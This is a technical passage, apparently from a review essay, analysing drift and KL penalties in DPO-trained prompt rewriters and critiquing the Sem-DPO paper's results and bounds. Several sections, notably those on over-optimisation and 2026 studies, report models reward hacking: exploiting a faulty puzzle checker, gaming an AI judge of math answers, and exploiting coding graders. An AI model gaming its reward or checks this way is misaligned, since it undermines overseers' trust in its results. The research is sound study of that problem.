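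All of this assumes that DPO training started from the SFT model, as is usual. Mohamed and colleagues describe their DPO baseline as fine-tuning "the same backbone", which could also mean the language model before any fine-tuning. In that case the DPO rows wouldn't show a recovery, but there would still be no sign that DPO did more harm than SFT.

### Higher preference at the cost of fidelity

The worry about preference training is that it makes pictures more likeable but less faithful to the request. Mohamed and colleagues write that DPO often improved preference scores over the original prompt while lowering the CLIP score. The CLIP score did fall in all six cases (two models on three test sets), but preference scores mostly didn't improve. Two preference scorers were used in each case, and of the twelve resulting comparisons with the original prompt, DPO scored higher in three and tied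 in one.

All three wins are on Lexica. Qwen's DPO version beat the original prompts there on both preference scores, by 0.0008 on HPSv2.1 and 0.055 on PickScore, but its CLIP score was 0.0126 lower. It traded a lower CLIP score for higher preference scores, though the gains are well under 1% and the loss is nearly 5%. GPT-2 scored 0.006 higher than the original prompts on PickScore but lower on HPSv2.1. Qwen's SFT version had already beaten the original prompts on PickScore, with an even lower CLIP score than the DPO version, so part of the trade predates DPO even on Lexica.

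On COCO, both DPO rewriters did worse than the original captions on every score, so a user would have done better without the rewriter.

The pattern is clearer in two older rewriters that Mohamed and colleagues tested alongside GPT-2. Promptist beat the original prompts on both preference scores on DiffusionDB and Lexica, but its CLIP scores were about 0.016 and 0.015 lower, respectively. BeautifulPrompt, from 2023, scored higher than the original prompts on HPSv2.1 on both datasets, but about 0.04 lower on CLIP. So some rewriters do raise preference scores while drifting from the request. We can't tell from these results which training stage caused the drift, because they include only the finished systems, not their SFT versions.

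The tables report HPSv2.1 and PickScore but omit ImageReward, whose choices DPO learned from. If the rewriters had learned to exploit ImageReward, its score would have risen without a similar rise in the other two, but readers can't check this without the ImageReward scores.

### Why DPO might have helped

The labels may explain the recovery. To build ImageReward, Xu and colleagues asked annotators to rate pictures for alignment with the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, and then to rank between four and nine pictures generated from the same prompt. They trained the scorer on the resulting 136,892 comparisons. It takes both the prompt and the picture as input, and on held-out prompts it matched people's choices 65% of the time, against 55% for the CLIP score. This training should give the scorer some tendency to reject a picture of three apples when the prompt specifies two.

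That works only if ImageReward is given the original prompt rather than the rewrite, and Mohamed and colleagues don't say which they used for labelling. The CLIP score was higher in all six cases, as one would expect if they used the original prompt, but this could have other causes.

DPO may just have taught the rewriters to change prompts less. On COCO, the original captions scored best on all three measures, so a rewriter that moved closer to copying its input would improve on all three, as the DPO-trained rewriters did. Dropping a few style words could also raise the CLIP score without changing what the picture shows.

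Mohamed and colleagues define drift as the distance between the original prompt and the rewrite. Measuring that distance for the SFT and DPO rewriters would help tell these explanations apart, and it would take little extra work because their training method already uses a frozen encoder. The 2025 version of the paper doesn't report these distances. The evidence that DPO drifts comes from generated images, whose CLIP scores also depend on style and on how well Stable Diffusion follows a long prompt.

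An average gain can also hide drift on individual prompts. Suppose DPO raised the CLIP score by 0.014 on 190 of the 200 DiffusionDB prompts and lowered it by 0.05 on the other 10. The mean would rise by 0.0108, the same gain Qwen showed. A rewriter could therefore have started to reverse the meaning of one prompt in twenty, perhaps through the displacement that Razin and colleagues describe, and still show an improvement in the table.

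One result, however, suggests that some of the training pairs moved the rewriters away from the request. When Mohamed and colleagues gave less weight to pairs whose chosen rewrite was far from the original prompt, the CLIP score was higher than with plain DPO in all six cases. But plain DPO, which used those pairs at full weight, still scored higher than SFT, so whatever moved the rewriters back toward the request had a larger effect. The data support the conclusion that DPO left much of the drift from SFT uncorrected, and that a different choice of weights corrected more of it.

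The final version of the paper adds a third language model and several variants of DPO. According to its abstract, which doesn't name the variants or give their scores, Sem-DPO outperformed them. That ranking doesn't show that the variants caused drift, because a variant can score below Sem-DPO and still improve on SFT, as plain DPO did. A variant that scored below its own SFT model would be evidence that preference training causes drift.

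### A test of the DPO step alone

The SFT rewriters in this experiment started so far below the original prompts that almost any further training might have helped them. A better test would begin with an SFT rewriter that is already faithful, trained on rewrites that people have checked against the requests. If DPO then lowered its fidelity, SFT couldn't be the cause.

Both versions of the rewriter would get the same held-out prompts. For each prompt, the experimenters would record each rewrite's distance from the original and use a vision model to answer yes-or-no questions about whether the pictures contain what the user requested. They would report the average change and the number of prompts that got worse. Running DPO again with the chosen and rejected labels assigned at random would show how much of the change comes from the scorer's preferences and how much from the extra training.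 Labelling the pairs twice, once with ImageReward given the original prompt and once with it given the rewrite, would show whether fidelity depends on which text the scorer receives.

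## Whether a KL penalty alone prevents drift

Promptist and the DPO rewriters in the Sem-DPO experiment all trained under a KL constraint, yet pictures made from their rewrites matched the requests less well than pictures made from the original prompts. The constraint may have been too weak. Mohamed and colleagues reported results only for β = 0.05, for both DPO and their own method, so their tables don't show what a larger β would have done. The exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, which DPO also starts from, gives part of the answer and is easy to calculate for small examples.

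### The optimum of the penalised objective

For a single prompt x, the objective is the average, over the rewrites that the rewriter produces, of

r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

The reward r equals β log exp(r / β), so it can move inside the logarithm. The objective becomes

−β · E[ log( π(y | x) / ( π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) ) ) ]

The expression under π(y | x) is nearly a probability distribution, except that it doesn't add up to one. Dividing it by its total, Z(x), turns it into a proper distribution, π_opt, and the objective is then

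β log Z(x) − β · KL( π ‖ π_opt )

The first term doesn't depend on the rewriter, and the KL divergence is never negative, so the best rewriter is π_opt. *FestDPO* (2026), which applies DPO to fast image generators, derives its optimum from the same objective.

Comparing two rewrites removes Z(x):

π_opt(y₁ | x) / π_opt(y₂ | x) = π_ref(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x) · exp( ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ) / β )

*GARDO* (2025), a method for training image generators, uses this ratio to explain reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without improving what the score is supposed to measure. If the reference model gives two outputs the same probability, the trained model is more likely to produce the one with the higher score.

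Here is an illustrative case. A user asks for two red apples on a plate, and the reference model produces only two rewrites. It writes a faithful one 90% of the time and one with three apples 10% of the time. The scorer prefers the picture of three apples 60 to 40. Under the Bradley–Terry model that preference corresponds to a reward gap of log(60/40), or 0.405, so the odds of drift at the optimum are

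(1/9) · 1.5^(1/β)

With β = 1, the odds are 0.167, and the drifted rewrite's share rises from 10% to 14%. With β = 0.2, it reaches 46%. With β = 0.05, the value in the Sem-DPO study, the odds are multiplied by 1.5²⁰, or about 3,325, and the share reaches 99.7%. At that β, a preference of only 53 to 47 would be enough to put three apples in half of the rewrites.

These percentages describe the objective's optimum, and real training, such as an hour of DPO, usually stops short of it. They also depend on the scale of the reward, so the 46% doesn't apply to Promptist, which used its coefficient of 0.2 with a different reward.

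### A reference model that has already drifted

The same formula can also predict less drift. If the scorer preferred the faithful rewrite 60 to 40, the optimum at β = 0.05 would cut the drifted share from 10% to about 0.003%. A small β amplifies the scorer's preference for either kind of rewrite, while a large β keeps the rewriter close to the reference model, including its existing rate of drift.

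That matters for rewriters because supervised fine-tuning often causes drift before preference training starts. The last column below shows an SFT model that already drifts 60% of the time and is then trained with a scorer that prefers the faithful rewrite 60 to 40. These numbers are also illustrative.

| β | Drifted share: reference drifts 10%, scorer prefers drift | Drifted share: reference drifts 60%, scorer prefers fidelity |
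|---|---|---|
| No training (reference model) | 10% | 60% |
| 1 | 14% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 46% | 16% |
| 0.05 | 99.7% | 0.05% |

In the last column, a stronger KL penalty increases drift. As β grows, exp(r / β) approaches 1 for every rewrite, so the optimum approaches the reference model. That model is the SFT rewriter, with any additions it has learned to make, such as napkins and digital paintings. If the scorer gave both rewrites the same reward, the drifted share would stay at 60% for every β.

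The Sem-DPO results look more like the last column than the middle one, because the SFT models had lower CLIP scores than the DPO models in all six cases. If the SFT models were also the reference models, as is usual, a larger β would probably have lowered the DPO models' scores towards those of the SFT models.

### The price of a word

Even with a faithful reference model, the penalty depends on how improbable a text is under that model, not on how much the text changes the request. If a rewriter switches to always producing one particular text, the KL divergence is −log π_ref of that text, measured in nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

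Say the reference model would write "three" in place of "two" 5% of the time, and the rest of the text stays as it was. Always writing "three" then costs log(1/0.05), or about 3 nats. Now take a faithful paraphrase of twelve words, each with a probability of 0.3. The reference model produces that exact text about once in 1.9 million attempts, so always producing it costs about 14 nats. With β = 0.05, the penalties are 0.15 for the wrong number of apples and 0.72 for the paraphrase. (The figures are again illustrative.)

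The comparison somewhat overstates the KL penalty for faithful rewriting, because a rewriter can lower the penalty by spreading its probability over many faithful wordings instead of settling on one. But a change of meaning still incurs little penalty when it takes only a word or two that were already fairly likely under the reference model. The penalty for unrequested additions can be even smaller. If an SFT model puts a napkin in one picture out of five, putting one in every picture adds only log 5, or 1.6 nats, of KL divergence.

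In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) make a similar point about language models in general. They note that "extremely small but well targeted perturbations" could change a model's behaviour substantially within a small KL budget, while other changes could raise the KL divergence without affecting the reward.

### Labels that leave no room for doubt

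Azar and colleagues also argue, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2023), that DPO's data can make the reward gap infinite. They introduce identity preference optimisation (IPO) as an alternative. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) summarises their argument as saying that when preferences are deterministic or nearly so, DPO overfits and the KL term stops mattering.

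In the two-apple example, if the scorer prefers the drifted rewrite (three apples) with probability p, the Bradley–Terry reward gap is log(p / (1 − p)). At 60% the gap is 0.405. At 99% it is 4.6, which gives the drifted rewrite a 92% share even with β = 1. At 100% the gap is infinite, and the faithful rewrite has zero probability at every finite β.

Training data for prompt rewriters can easily reach that extreme, because the higher-scoring rewrite in a pair always becomes the chosen one. The drifted rewrite might win only 60% of the time if the image model drew both rewrites repeatedly. But if the pair appears once in the data, it has one label, and the DPO loss keeps falling as the model widens the gap between the two rewrites. The rewriter shares its parameters across thousands of prompts, so conflicting labels on similar pairs will offset some of this, unless the scorer has a consistent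 bias.

*Alignment For Performance Improvement in Conversation Bots* (2024) traces the overfitting in Azar and colleagues' account to two causes in combination. DPO applies an unbounded function to the preference probability, and it doesn't train an explicit reward model. IPO uses the probability itself, which can't exceed 1. The resulting loss for one pair is

( h − 1 / (2τ) )²

where h is the chosen rewrite's log-ratio to the reference model minus the rejected one's, and τ plays the role of β. Unlike DPO's loss, this one has a minimum at a finite gap. With τ = 1, a label that always favours three apples raises their share from 10% to only 15%. With τ = 0.05 the target gap is 10 nats and the share exceeds 99.9%, so IPO makes the coefficient count again but doesn't make a small one safe.

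DPO also controls only the ratio between the probabilities of the two rated answers, which makes likelihood displacement possible, and *Preference as Reward* points out that IPO has the same weakness. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three possible answers. The data contain one vote for the first answer over the second and one vote the other way. Splitting the probability evenly between those two minimises the DPO loss, but so does putting all of it on the third answer, which nobody rated. For a rewriter, the rated pair could be two faithful prompts about two apples, and the unrated text could be a prompt about three apples.

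Another remedy is to change the penalty. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) shows that DPO needs a large β to avoid overfitting to the reward, which limits how much it can learn. The paper proposes a chi-squared penalty, which avoids over-optimisation at smaller values of β. The KL penalty averages the logarithm of π / π_ref, whereas the chi-squared penalty averages the ratio itself, so it rises much faster when a rewrite that was very rare under the reference model becomes common. It therefore guards better against strange new outputs, but not against habits the SFT model already has.

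### What a small divergence guarantees

The KL penalty does offer some protection, and Pinsker's inequality says how much. For any event, the probabilities under two distributions differ by at most √(KL/2). If the event is "the rewrite has drifted", then

drifted share after training ≤ drifted share of the reference model + √(KL/2)

The bound holds for any definition of drift and any scorer, and it also holds on average over many prompts. If people found that a reference model drifts on 2% of requests, and training kept the divergence at 0.02 nats, the trained rewriter could drift on at most 12%.

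The guarantee weakens quickly as β falls, though. In the first two-apple case, the optimum at β = 1 is only 0.009 nats from the reference model, and the bound is 17% against an actual share of 14%. At β = 0.2 the divergence is 0.42 nats, and the bound is 56% against an actual 46%. At β = 0.05 the divergence is 2.28 nats and the bound is above 100%. From 2 nats upward, √(KL/2) is at least 1, so the inequality places no limit on the share for any reference model.

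Two nats is a small KL divergence. Picking the highest-scoring of n samples gives a divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, a standard formula that Gao and colleagues use in their experiments. This equals 2 nats at about n = 20, so choosing the best of 20 rewrites reaches the guaranteed limit without any training.

When drift is rare, Pinsker's inequality is loose, and an exact calculation gives a tighter limit. If the reference model drifts 1% of the time, a rewriter within 2 nats of it can drift at most 58% of the time, and one that always drifts must be at least 4.6 nats away. If the reference model drifts once in a million rewrites, that minimum rises to 13.8 nats. A KL penalty can therefore be an effective safeguard if the rewriter was very faithful after SFT.

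Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a related limit that doesn't become empty at 2 nats. They assume that the true rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that the reference model chooses among the answers without regard to reward. For any positive number t, a model within K nats of the reference can then raise the average true reward by at most K/t + tσ²/2. The tightest choice of t gives

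gain ≤ σ √(2K)

The same argument also limits how far the mean of a normally distributed fidelity score can fall. For example, if the CLIP scores of a reference model's rewrites had a standard deviation of 0.02, a divergence of 0.5 nats could lower the mean by at most 0.02, and 2 nats by at most 0.04.

But the same work suggests a reason to allow far more divergence than that. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to label up to 300,000 pairs of answers and trained models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on the labels. The best gain they achieved grew roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Under their theory, the KL budget should grow like log(pM), where p is the fraction of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. For 50,000 comparisons and p = 1%, that is about 6 nats. A budget chosen to maximize preference score from the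 data could therefore be well past the point where Pinsker's inequality gives any guarantee about fidelity.

### Over-optimisation in language models

Experiments on language models are older and much more thorough than those on rewriters. Gao and colleagues avoided the expense of human raters by letting a 6-billion-parameter reward model define the true reward. It labelled pairs of answers, and the team trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded both scores. The proxy score kept climbing, while the true score rose and later fell. In reinforcement learning the true score followed

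R = d ( a − b log d )

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, and a and b depend on the proxy. More preference data gave higher true scores and less over-optimisation.

Gao and colleagues then added KL penalties of several sizes. At a given divergence, a penalty raised the proxy score but not the true score. The true score stayed on the same curve and only settled sooner, much as it would if training were stopped early. They caution that this result could be sensitive to the training settings. If the result holds for prompt rewriters, either a KL penalty or early stopping would help against drift that appears late in training, but neither would undo drift from SFT.

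DPO showed the same problem when Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested it, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia language models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of β for each. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell for all three methods. Models with a small β did best after seeing only a quarter of the data, then got worse while the divergence kept rising.

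These results also partly support KL control. A larger β kept the divergence lower, and over-optimisation was milder at low divergence. IPO stayed closer to the reference model than DPO at the same setting, as expected from Azar and colleagues' argument, and the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no over-optimisation.

But Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that when the KL budget was small, an answer's length better predicted the reward implied by the trained model, which is the log-ratio between the trained and reference probabilities. They suggest that a model with little room to change relies more on simple features. Writing more is one of the simplest changes a prompt rewriter can make, and longer prompts tend to include extra objects and scenery. Nobody seems to have checked whether small KL budgets have this effect on rewriters.

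Whether a KL penalty prevents drift also depends on how the scorer's errors are distributed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward as true quality plus an error. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are not very rare, a model can earn an enormous average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference model, without being any better than it.

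For example, suppose that for every large t, one answer in t² has a reward error of t or more. Raising the frequency of those answers to one in t adds at least about 1 to the average reward. This increases the KL divergence by 0.036 nats when t = 100, but by only 0.0008 nats when t = 10,000. The increase keeps shrinking as t grows, so no penalty coefficient is large enough to rule out this change. If the errors are instead light-tailed and unrelated to true quality, weakening the penalty can raise true quality without limit.

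Kwa and colleagues found that two open reward models for text looked light-tailed, although one test was ambiguous. They also searched for answers with extremely high rewards, but the best ones were so improbable that using one of them 1% of the time would have raised the KL divergence by about 13 nats for a negligible gain. Image scorers are probably also safe from the catastrophic version, because a bounded reward prevents it and a CLIP score can't exceed 1. The assumption that errors are unrelated to quality is harder to defend. If a user asks for two apples but three make a fuller, prettier picture, the scorer's error is largest when the rewrite gets the number wrong.

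### Recent attempts with stronger penalties

Most tests from 2026 found that a stronger KL penalty is not a dependable fix. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the proxy experiment with a 120-billion-parameter model as the source of truth and smaller language models as judges. When the judges scored without reasoning first, the models trained on them soon earned rising scores from the judges and falling scores from the large model. KL coefficients from 0.001 to 0.1 led to about as much reward hacking as no penalty.

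*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri et al., 2026) tested a number puzzle with a deliberately faulty answer checker. With the checker as the only reward, the model exploited the fault more than 96% of the time at every KL setting they tried. The rate fell to about 1% when they trained a second model to tell human solutions from generated ones and included its output in the reward. Damani and colleagues argue that KL works token by token, whereas the qualities people want are properties of the whole answer. Their successful method also included a KL term, but the improvement came from a reward that better measured what they wanted.

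A heavy KL penalty can stop reward hacking, but it can also block most of the useful learning. In coding tasks with an exploitable grader, *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports a hacking rate of 49.8% without regularisation. Increasing the KL weight suppressed the hacking, but it also kept accuracy within 3 points of the untrained model's. The formula for the optimum predicts this when β is large.

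*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the KL penalty with a penalty on the size of the gradient. This steers training towards regions where small changes to the model barely affect the reward and where reward models are more accurate. The gradient penalty did better than a KL penalty in several language-model experiments, and in one it stopped a model from gaming an AI judge of mathematics answers. Periodically resetting the reference model also improved results with the KL penalty. Resets would stop the penalty from pulling a rewriter back to a drifted SFT model, but the new reference would be no more closely tied to the user's request.

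### Image generators, and the missing test on rewriters

Two studies from November 2026 varied the KL penalty while training image generators. This is closer to the rewriter's situation because the output is a picture that should match a prompt. *Preserving Pretrained CFG Structure in RL for Diffusion Models* (2026) tested coefficients of 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01 on the Z-Image model under four reward settings. A stronger penalty sometimes made pictures match their prompts better, but not consistently, and often with lower reward or worse quality in some other respect.

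*What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (2026) provides the best evidence for the penalty, though it is visible only when the results are separated by prompt. The study used 553 prompts to compare two versions of an image generator, one trained with a KL term and one without. The version without KL had an average success rate only 0.006 higher, but the two versions' success rates differed by more than 0.1 on 117 prompts. The version without KL did better on 62 of these and worse on 55.

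Ten prompts scored more than 0.1 below the untrained model after training without the KL penalty, compared with one after training with it. For "a cow and a horse", the untrained model succeeded in 9 of 32 pictures, the version trained with the penalty in 30, and the version trained without it in 3. For "a brown orange", the version without the penalty produced a dried slice of orange. The penalty also limited improvement on some prompts. On each of four prompts, the version with the penalty succeeded at most 3 times out of 32, while the version without it succeeded at least 25 times.

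A KL penalty can protect individual requests even when the averages don't show it. But image generators and prompt rewriters have different kinds of reference models. An image generator's reference is the pretrained model, which learned to draw what captions describe, so staying near it helps preserve the match between picture and prompt. A rewriter's reference is usually an SFT model that learned to add material to short requests.

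No published study of a prompt rewriter appears to have varied the KL coefficient and measured drift. Yun and colleagues came closest. They trained PAG with β at 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 and found no significant differences, except that the smallest value produced repetitive rewrites and poor performance. But they reported only reward and diversity. The reward adds Promptist's capped relevance term to the aesthetic score, so it could stay steady if relevance fell while the aesthetic score rose.

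One could check this directly by repeating the proposed test of the DPO step at several values of β, starting from both a faithful SFT model and one trained in the usual way on elaborate prompts. The two-apple calculation predicts that if the scorer favours drift, raising β will reduce drift with either model, but never below the SFT model's own level. If the scorer favours fidelity, raising β will increase drift with both by preserving more of the SFT model's own drift, and the usual SFT model starts with much more.

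## Weighting preference pairs by meaning, and what the Sem-DPO bounds prove

Neither the DPO loss nor a KL penalty compares the chosen rewrite with the original prompt. Mohamed and colleagues add that comparison by giving each preference pair a weight:

W(x, y_w) = exp( −α · d(x, y_w) )

Here d is the cosine distance that the paper uses to define drift, and α ≥ 0 sets how steeply the weight W falls as the chosen rewrite moves away from the original prompt. Sem-DPO multiplies the pair's DPO loss by W. With α = 8, the setting in the main experiments, a chosen rewrite at a distance of 0.05 gets a weight of 0.67, one at 0.2 gets 0.20, and one at 0.4 gets 0.04. With α = 0, every weight is 1, so the method is plain DPO.

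Sem-DPO computes the weights once, before training, because the encoder is frozen and the training texts are fixed. Training took about an hour and ten minutes, compared with an hour for DPO.

One argument for such weights is that preference labels are crude. In *Learning from Noisy Preferences*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that a single label merges aesthetics, detail and semantic alignment, and show that this produces conflicting gradients when DPO trains an image generator. Sem-DPO uses distance as a rough indicator of which labels are less reliable.

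### What the weight leaves alone

W is a positive constant for each pair, so it changes the size of the pair's gradient but not its direction. If the chosen rewrite asks for three apples and the rejected one asks for two, training still raises the probability of the chosen rewrite relative to the rejected one, but more slowly.

The weight also ignores the rejected rewrite. If the chosen rewrite is at a distance of 0.3 and the rejected one is at 0.6, the pair favours fidelity, but its weight is only 0.09. The weight is the same if the rejected rewrite is at 0.05, although the pair then favours drift.

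The Sem-DPO weights also don't depend on anything the rewriter produces during training, so they stay the same even if likelihood displacement shifts probability to text that appears in no pair. Weighted preference optimisation (WPO), an earlier method described in *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026), updates its weights as the model changes. But it keeps DPO's objective, so both answers in a pair can still lose probability.

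Sem-DPO gives the most weight, close to 1, to pairs whose winning prompt is nearly a copy of the original. That may be a sensible default when the original prompt is clear, but it also means that a higher CLIP score could come from a rewriter that has learned to change prompts less.

### When the weights change the optimum

The weights can do more than slow training down if the data contain disagreements. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, derived the optimum of weighted DPO when the same pair of answers, a and b, sometimes gets one label and sometimes the other. Let q be the share of labels that favour a, g_a the weight when a wins, and g_b the weight when b wins. The best value of u, the input to the logistic function in the DPO loss, is

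u = log( q / (1 − q) ) + log( g_a / g_b )

Plain DPO has only the first term. With the Sem-DPO weights, the second term equals −α( d(x, a) − d(x, b) ). The optimum is therefore the same as plain DPO's with the reward r(x, y) − α · d(x, y), which penalizes drift. The penalty also takes the losing rewrite into account, because each rewrite wins under one of the two labels.

In the earlier apple example, where the scorer preferred three apples 60 to 40, the optimum of plain DPO at β = 0.05 had 99.7% drift. Weighting the pairs with α = 8 cuts the drifted share at the optimum to 0.004% if the encoder places the three-apple rewrite 0.1 further from the original prompt than the faithful one. If the difference is only 0.02, the share is still 94%. At a difference of about 0.05, the penalty cancels the scorer's preference, so the drifted share is about 10%, as in the reference model. If the encoder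 places the faithful rewrite further away, the weights make the drift worse.

This calculation needs both labels, but a scorer usually labels each pair once. With q = 1, the first term is infinite, so no finite ratio of weights can change the optimum.

### Pairs that a model can fit completely

Research on image and text classifiers suggests what happens then. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with weights that favoured one class by up to 256 to 1. The weights strongly affected predictions early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data, the share of images labelled "dog" no longer clearly depended on them. The effect also faded when they fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025)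 later found a similar early effect on image classification.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved part of this for linear models. If a model can classify every training example correctly, gradient descent converges to the same decision boundary for any positive weights, and the weights affect only how quickly it converges. If some examples conflict, the weights do change the solution, which agrees with the formula for pairs that receive both labels.

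*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) traced the effect to the shape of the loss. The logistic loss shrinks exponentially once an example is classified correctly, which leads training to the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest examples. Giving an example a whole-number weight is equivalent to repeating it that many times, and repetition doesn't move that boundary. With a loss that shrinks more slowly, the weights kept their influence.

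DPO uses the logistic loss too, as *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes. When u is large, the loss is close to exp(−u), so the Sem-DPO loss is close to

exp( −α · d ) · exp( −u ) = exp( −( u + α · d ) )

Sem-DPO treats a muted pair as if its u were already higher by α · d, which is 3.2 for a distance of 0.4 and α = 8. Muted pairs can still catch up with the others, because this offset is fixed while u can keep growing, and a pair's gradient fades once the model has fitted it.

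For example, a model might learn two pairs independently, with weights of 0.67 and 0.04. When it gives the first pair's winner a 73% chance of beating its rival, it gives the second pair's winner only 52%. After a hundred times as much training, those chances rise to 99.6% and 94%, so the model has also learned the second pair's drifted preference, even though its weight was about sixteen times smaller.

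An hour of training probably ends well before that. At β = 0.05, raising u by 3.2 requires the two log-ratios to move 64 nats apart. Conflicts between similar pairs may also let the weights affect the solution for longer. But the benefit of Sem-DPO could shrink with many more passes over the same pairs. Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, preserved some of the weights' effect, while dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, did not.

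### Scores with the weights

Mohamed and colleagues tested Sem-DPO and their DPO baseline on the same prompts with the same two language models. The last two columns compare Sem-DPO's CLIP score with those of plain DPO and the original prompts.

| Test set | Rewriter | CLIP score | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | CLIP against DPO | CLIP against original prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | Qwen | 0.2618 | 0.2749 | 21.6433 | +2.3% | +0.7% |
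| DiffusionDB | Qwen | 0.2629 | 0.2314 | 19.8464 | +6.2% | +1.1% |
| Lexica | Qwen | 0.2734 | 0.2371 | 20.2857 | +7.1% | +2.1% |
| COCO | GPT-2 | 0.2639 | 0.2581 | 21.4289 | +9.8% | +1.5% |
| DiffusionDB | GPT-2 | 0.2531 | 0.2181 | 19.7519 | +4.3% | −2.7% |
| Lexica | GPT-2 | 0.2604 | 0.2247 | 20.1341 | +7.7% | −2.8% |

Sem-DPO beat plain DPO on all three scores in all six cases. It also beat the original prompts on both preference scores in every case, which plain DPO rarely did, and on CLIP in four cases. With Qwen, it raised preference scores without lowering the average CLIP score. With GPT-2 on DiffusionDB and Lexica, the average CLIP score was still lower than with the original prompts, but the drop was smaller than with plain DPO.

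The gains are smaller than the abstract reports. It says Sem-DPO improves CLIP similarity by 8–12% over DPO, but the gains in the 2025 tables range from 2.3% to 9.8% and average 6.2%, and only one of the six reaches 8%. For human-preference scores, the abstract reports gains of 5–9%, but the HPSv2.1 gains range from 0.5% to 11.9% and the PickScore gains are at most about 4%. Mohamed and colleagues kept both ranges in the abstract of the 2026 version.

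On DiffusionDB, the older Promptist system beat the GPT-2 version of Sem-DPO on both preference scores. Sem-DPO also came slightly behind both Promptist and the original prompts in the team's average of normalised scores for that test set.

Sem-DPO beat DPO on 53.5% of prompts by CLIP score, the measure of fidelity. Its win rate was higher on the preference scores, at 57.2% by PickScore and 67.3% by HPSv2.1.

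The training signal and the test may also overlap. Mohamed and colleagues mention that the weight inherits biases from CLIP embeddings, which suggests that CLIP supplied the distances. If it did, part of the gain in CLIP score could reflect how CLIP measures similarity. A question-based check of the pictures would avoid this.

The published examples contain no contradictions, but they do include additions the user didn't request. For "Realistic robotic spider poster", Sem-DPO appended "highly detailed, digital art by", apparently breaking off before an artist's name. For a cinematic jungle tree house, it added "very detailed and fantasy landscape". Promptist learned the same kinds of suffix from gallery prompts.

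### How strong the weight should be

Mohamed and colleagues also varied α. Values of 1 and 2 gave results close to plain DPO. The CLIP score peaked at about 0.272 with α = 4 and was about 0.270 with α = 8. All the scores fell from α = 10 upward, and the CLIP score was about 0.266 with α = 15.

The decline may occur because the weights become too small for the rewriter to learn much. At α = 15, a chosen rewrite at a distance of 0.2 has a weight of 0.05. So a large enough α can preserve the drift that SFT introduced, much as a strong KL penalty can.

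Sem-DPO gives inconsistent advice on choosing α. In one place it recommends 4 for preserving meaning and 8 for maximising preference, and in another it recommends 4 for both. The main experiments used 8. The CLIP scores at 4 and 8 differ by about 0.002, with no error margins given, so the sweep doesn't give a strong reason to prefer either.

A useful control would be to shuffle the weights among the preference pairs. The total weight would stay the same, but the weights would no longer depend on meaning. If the shuffled version scored as well as Sem-DPO, the gain would have come from the smaller updates.

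### The filtering bound

Mohamed and colleagues support the method with two mathematical propositions. One compares Sem-DPO with a hard filter, which keeps every pair whose chosen rewrite lies within a distance τ of the original prompt and discards the rest. If the loss for a single pair never exceeds M, the proposition states that the two average losses differ by at most

M ( 1 − exp( −ατ ) )

This is wrong for small α. At α = 0 the formula gives zero, but Sem-DPO then keeps every pair at full weight, while the filter drops the pairs beyond τ. If 30% of the pairs lie beyond τ and every pair has its starting loss of 0.693, the two average losses differ by 0.208.

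The proof considers only one side of the threshold. Just inside it, the filter has a weight of 1 and Sem-DPO has exp(−ατ), so they differ by 1 − exp(−ατ). Just outside, the filter has a weight of 0, so they differ by exp(−ατ). The correct bound uses whichever is larger:

M · max( 1 − exp( −ατ ), exp( −ατ ) )

The published formula is valid when ατ is at least log 2 (0.693), so with α = 8, τ must be at least 0.087. The corrected bound is 0.80M when α = 8 and τ = 0.2. It can never be smaller than M/2, so no choice of α makes the exponential weight a close approximation to the filter for every possible dataset.

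The assumption about M is also awkward, because the DPO loss has no upper limit if the model can rank a pair ever more wrongly. Even a small difference between two losses wouldn't guarantee similar minimisers, which are what matter for the trained rewriter.

### The drift bound

The other proposition is the basis for the claim that Sem-DPO keeps prompts within "a provably bounded neighborhood of the original text". Let e(x) and e(y) be the embeddings of the original prompt and the rewrite, and let E(G(y)) be the embedding of the picture that the image model G draws from y. Then

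‖e(x) − E(G(y))‖ ≤ ‖e(x) − e(y)‖ + ‖e(y) − E(G(y))‖

This is the triangle inequality. Going directly from one point to another is never longer than going through a third. Mohamed and colleagues assume that the last distance, the image model's error, is at most a small constant ε, so the distance from the original prompt to the picture is at most the prompt drift plus ε.

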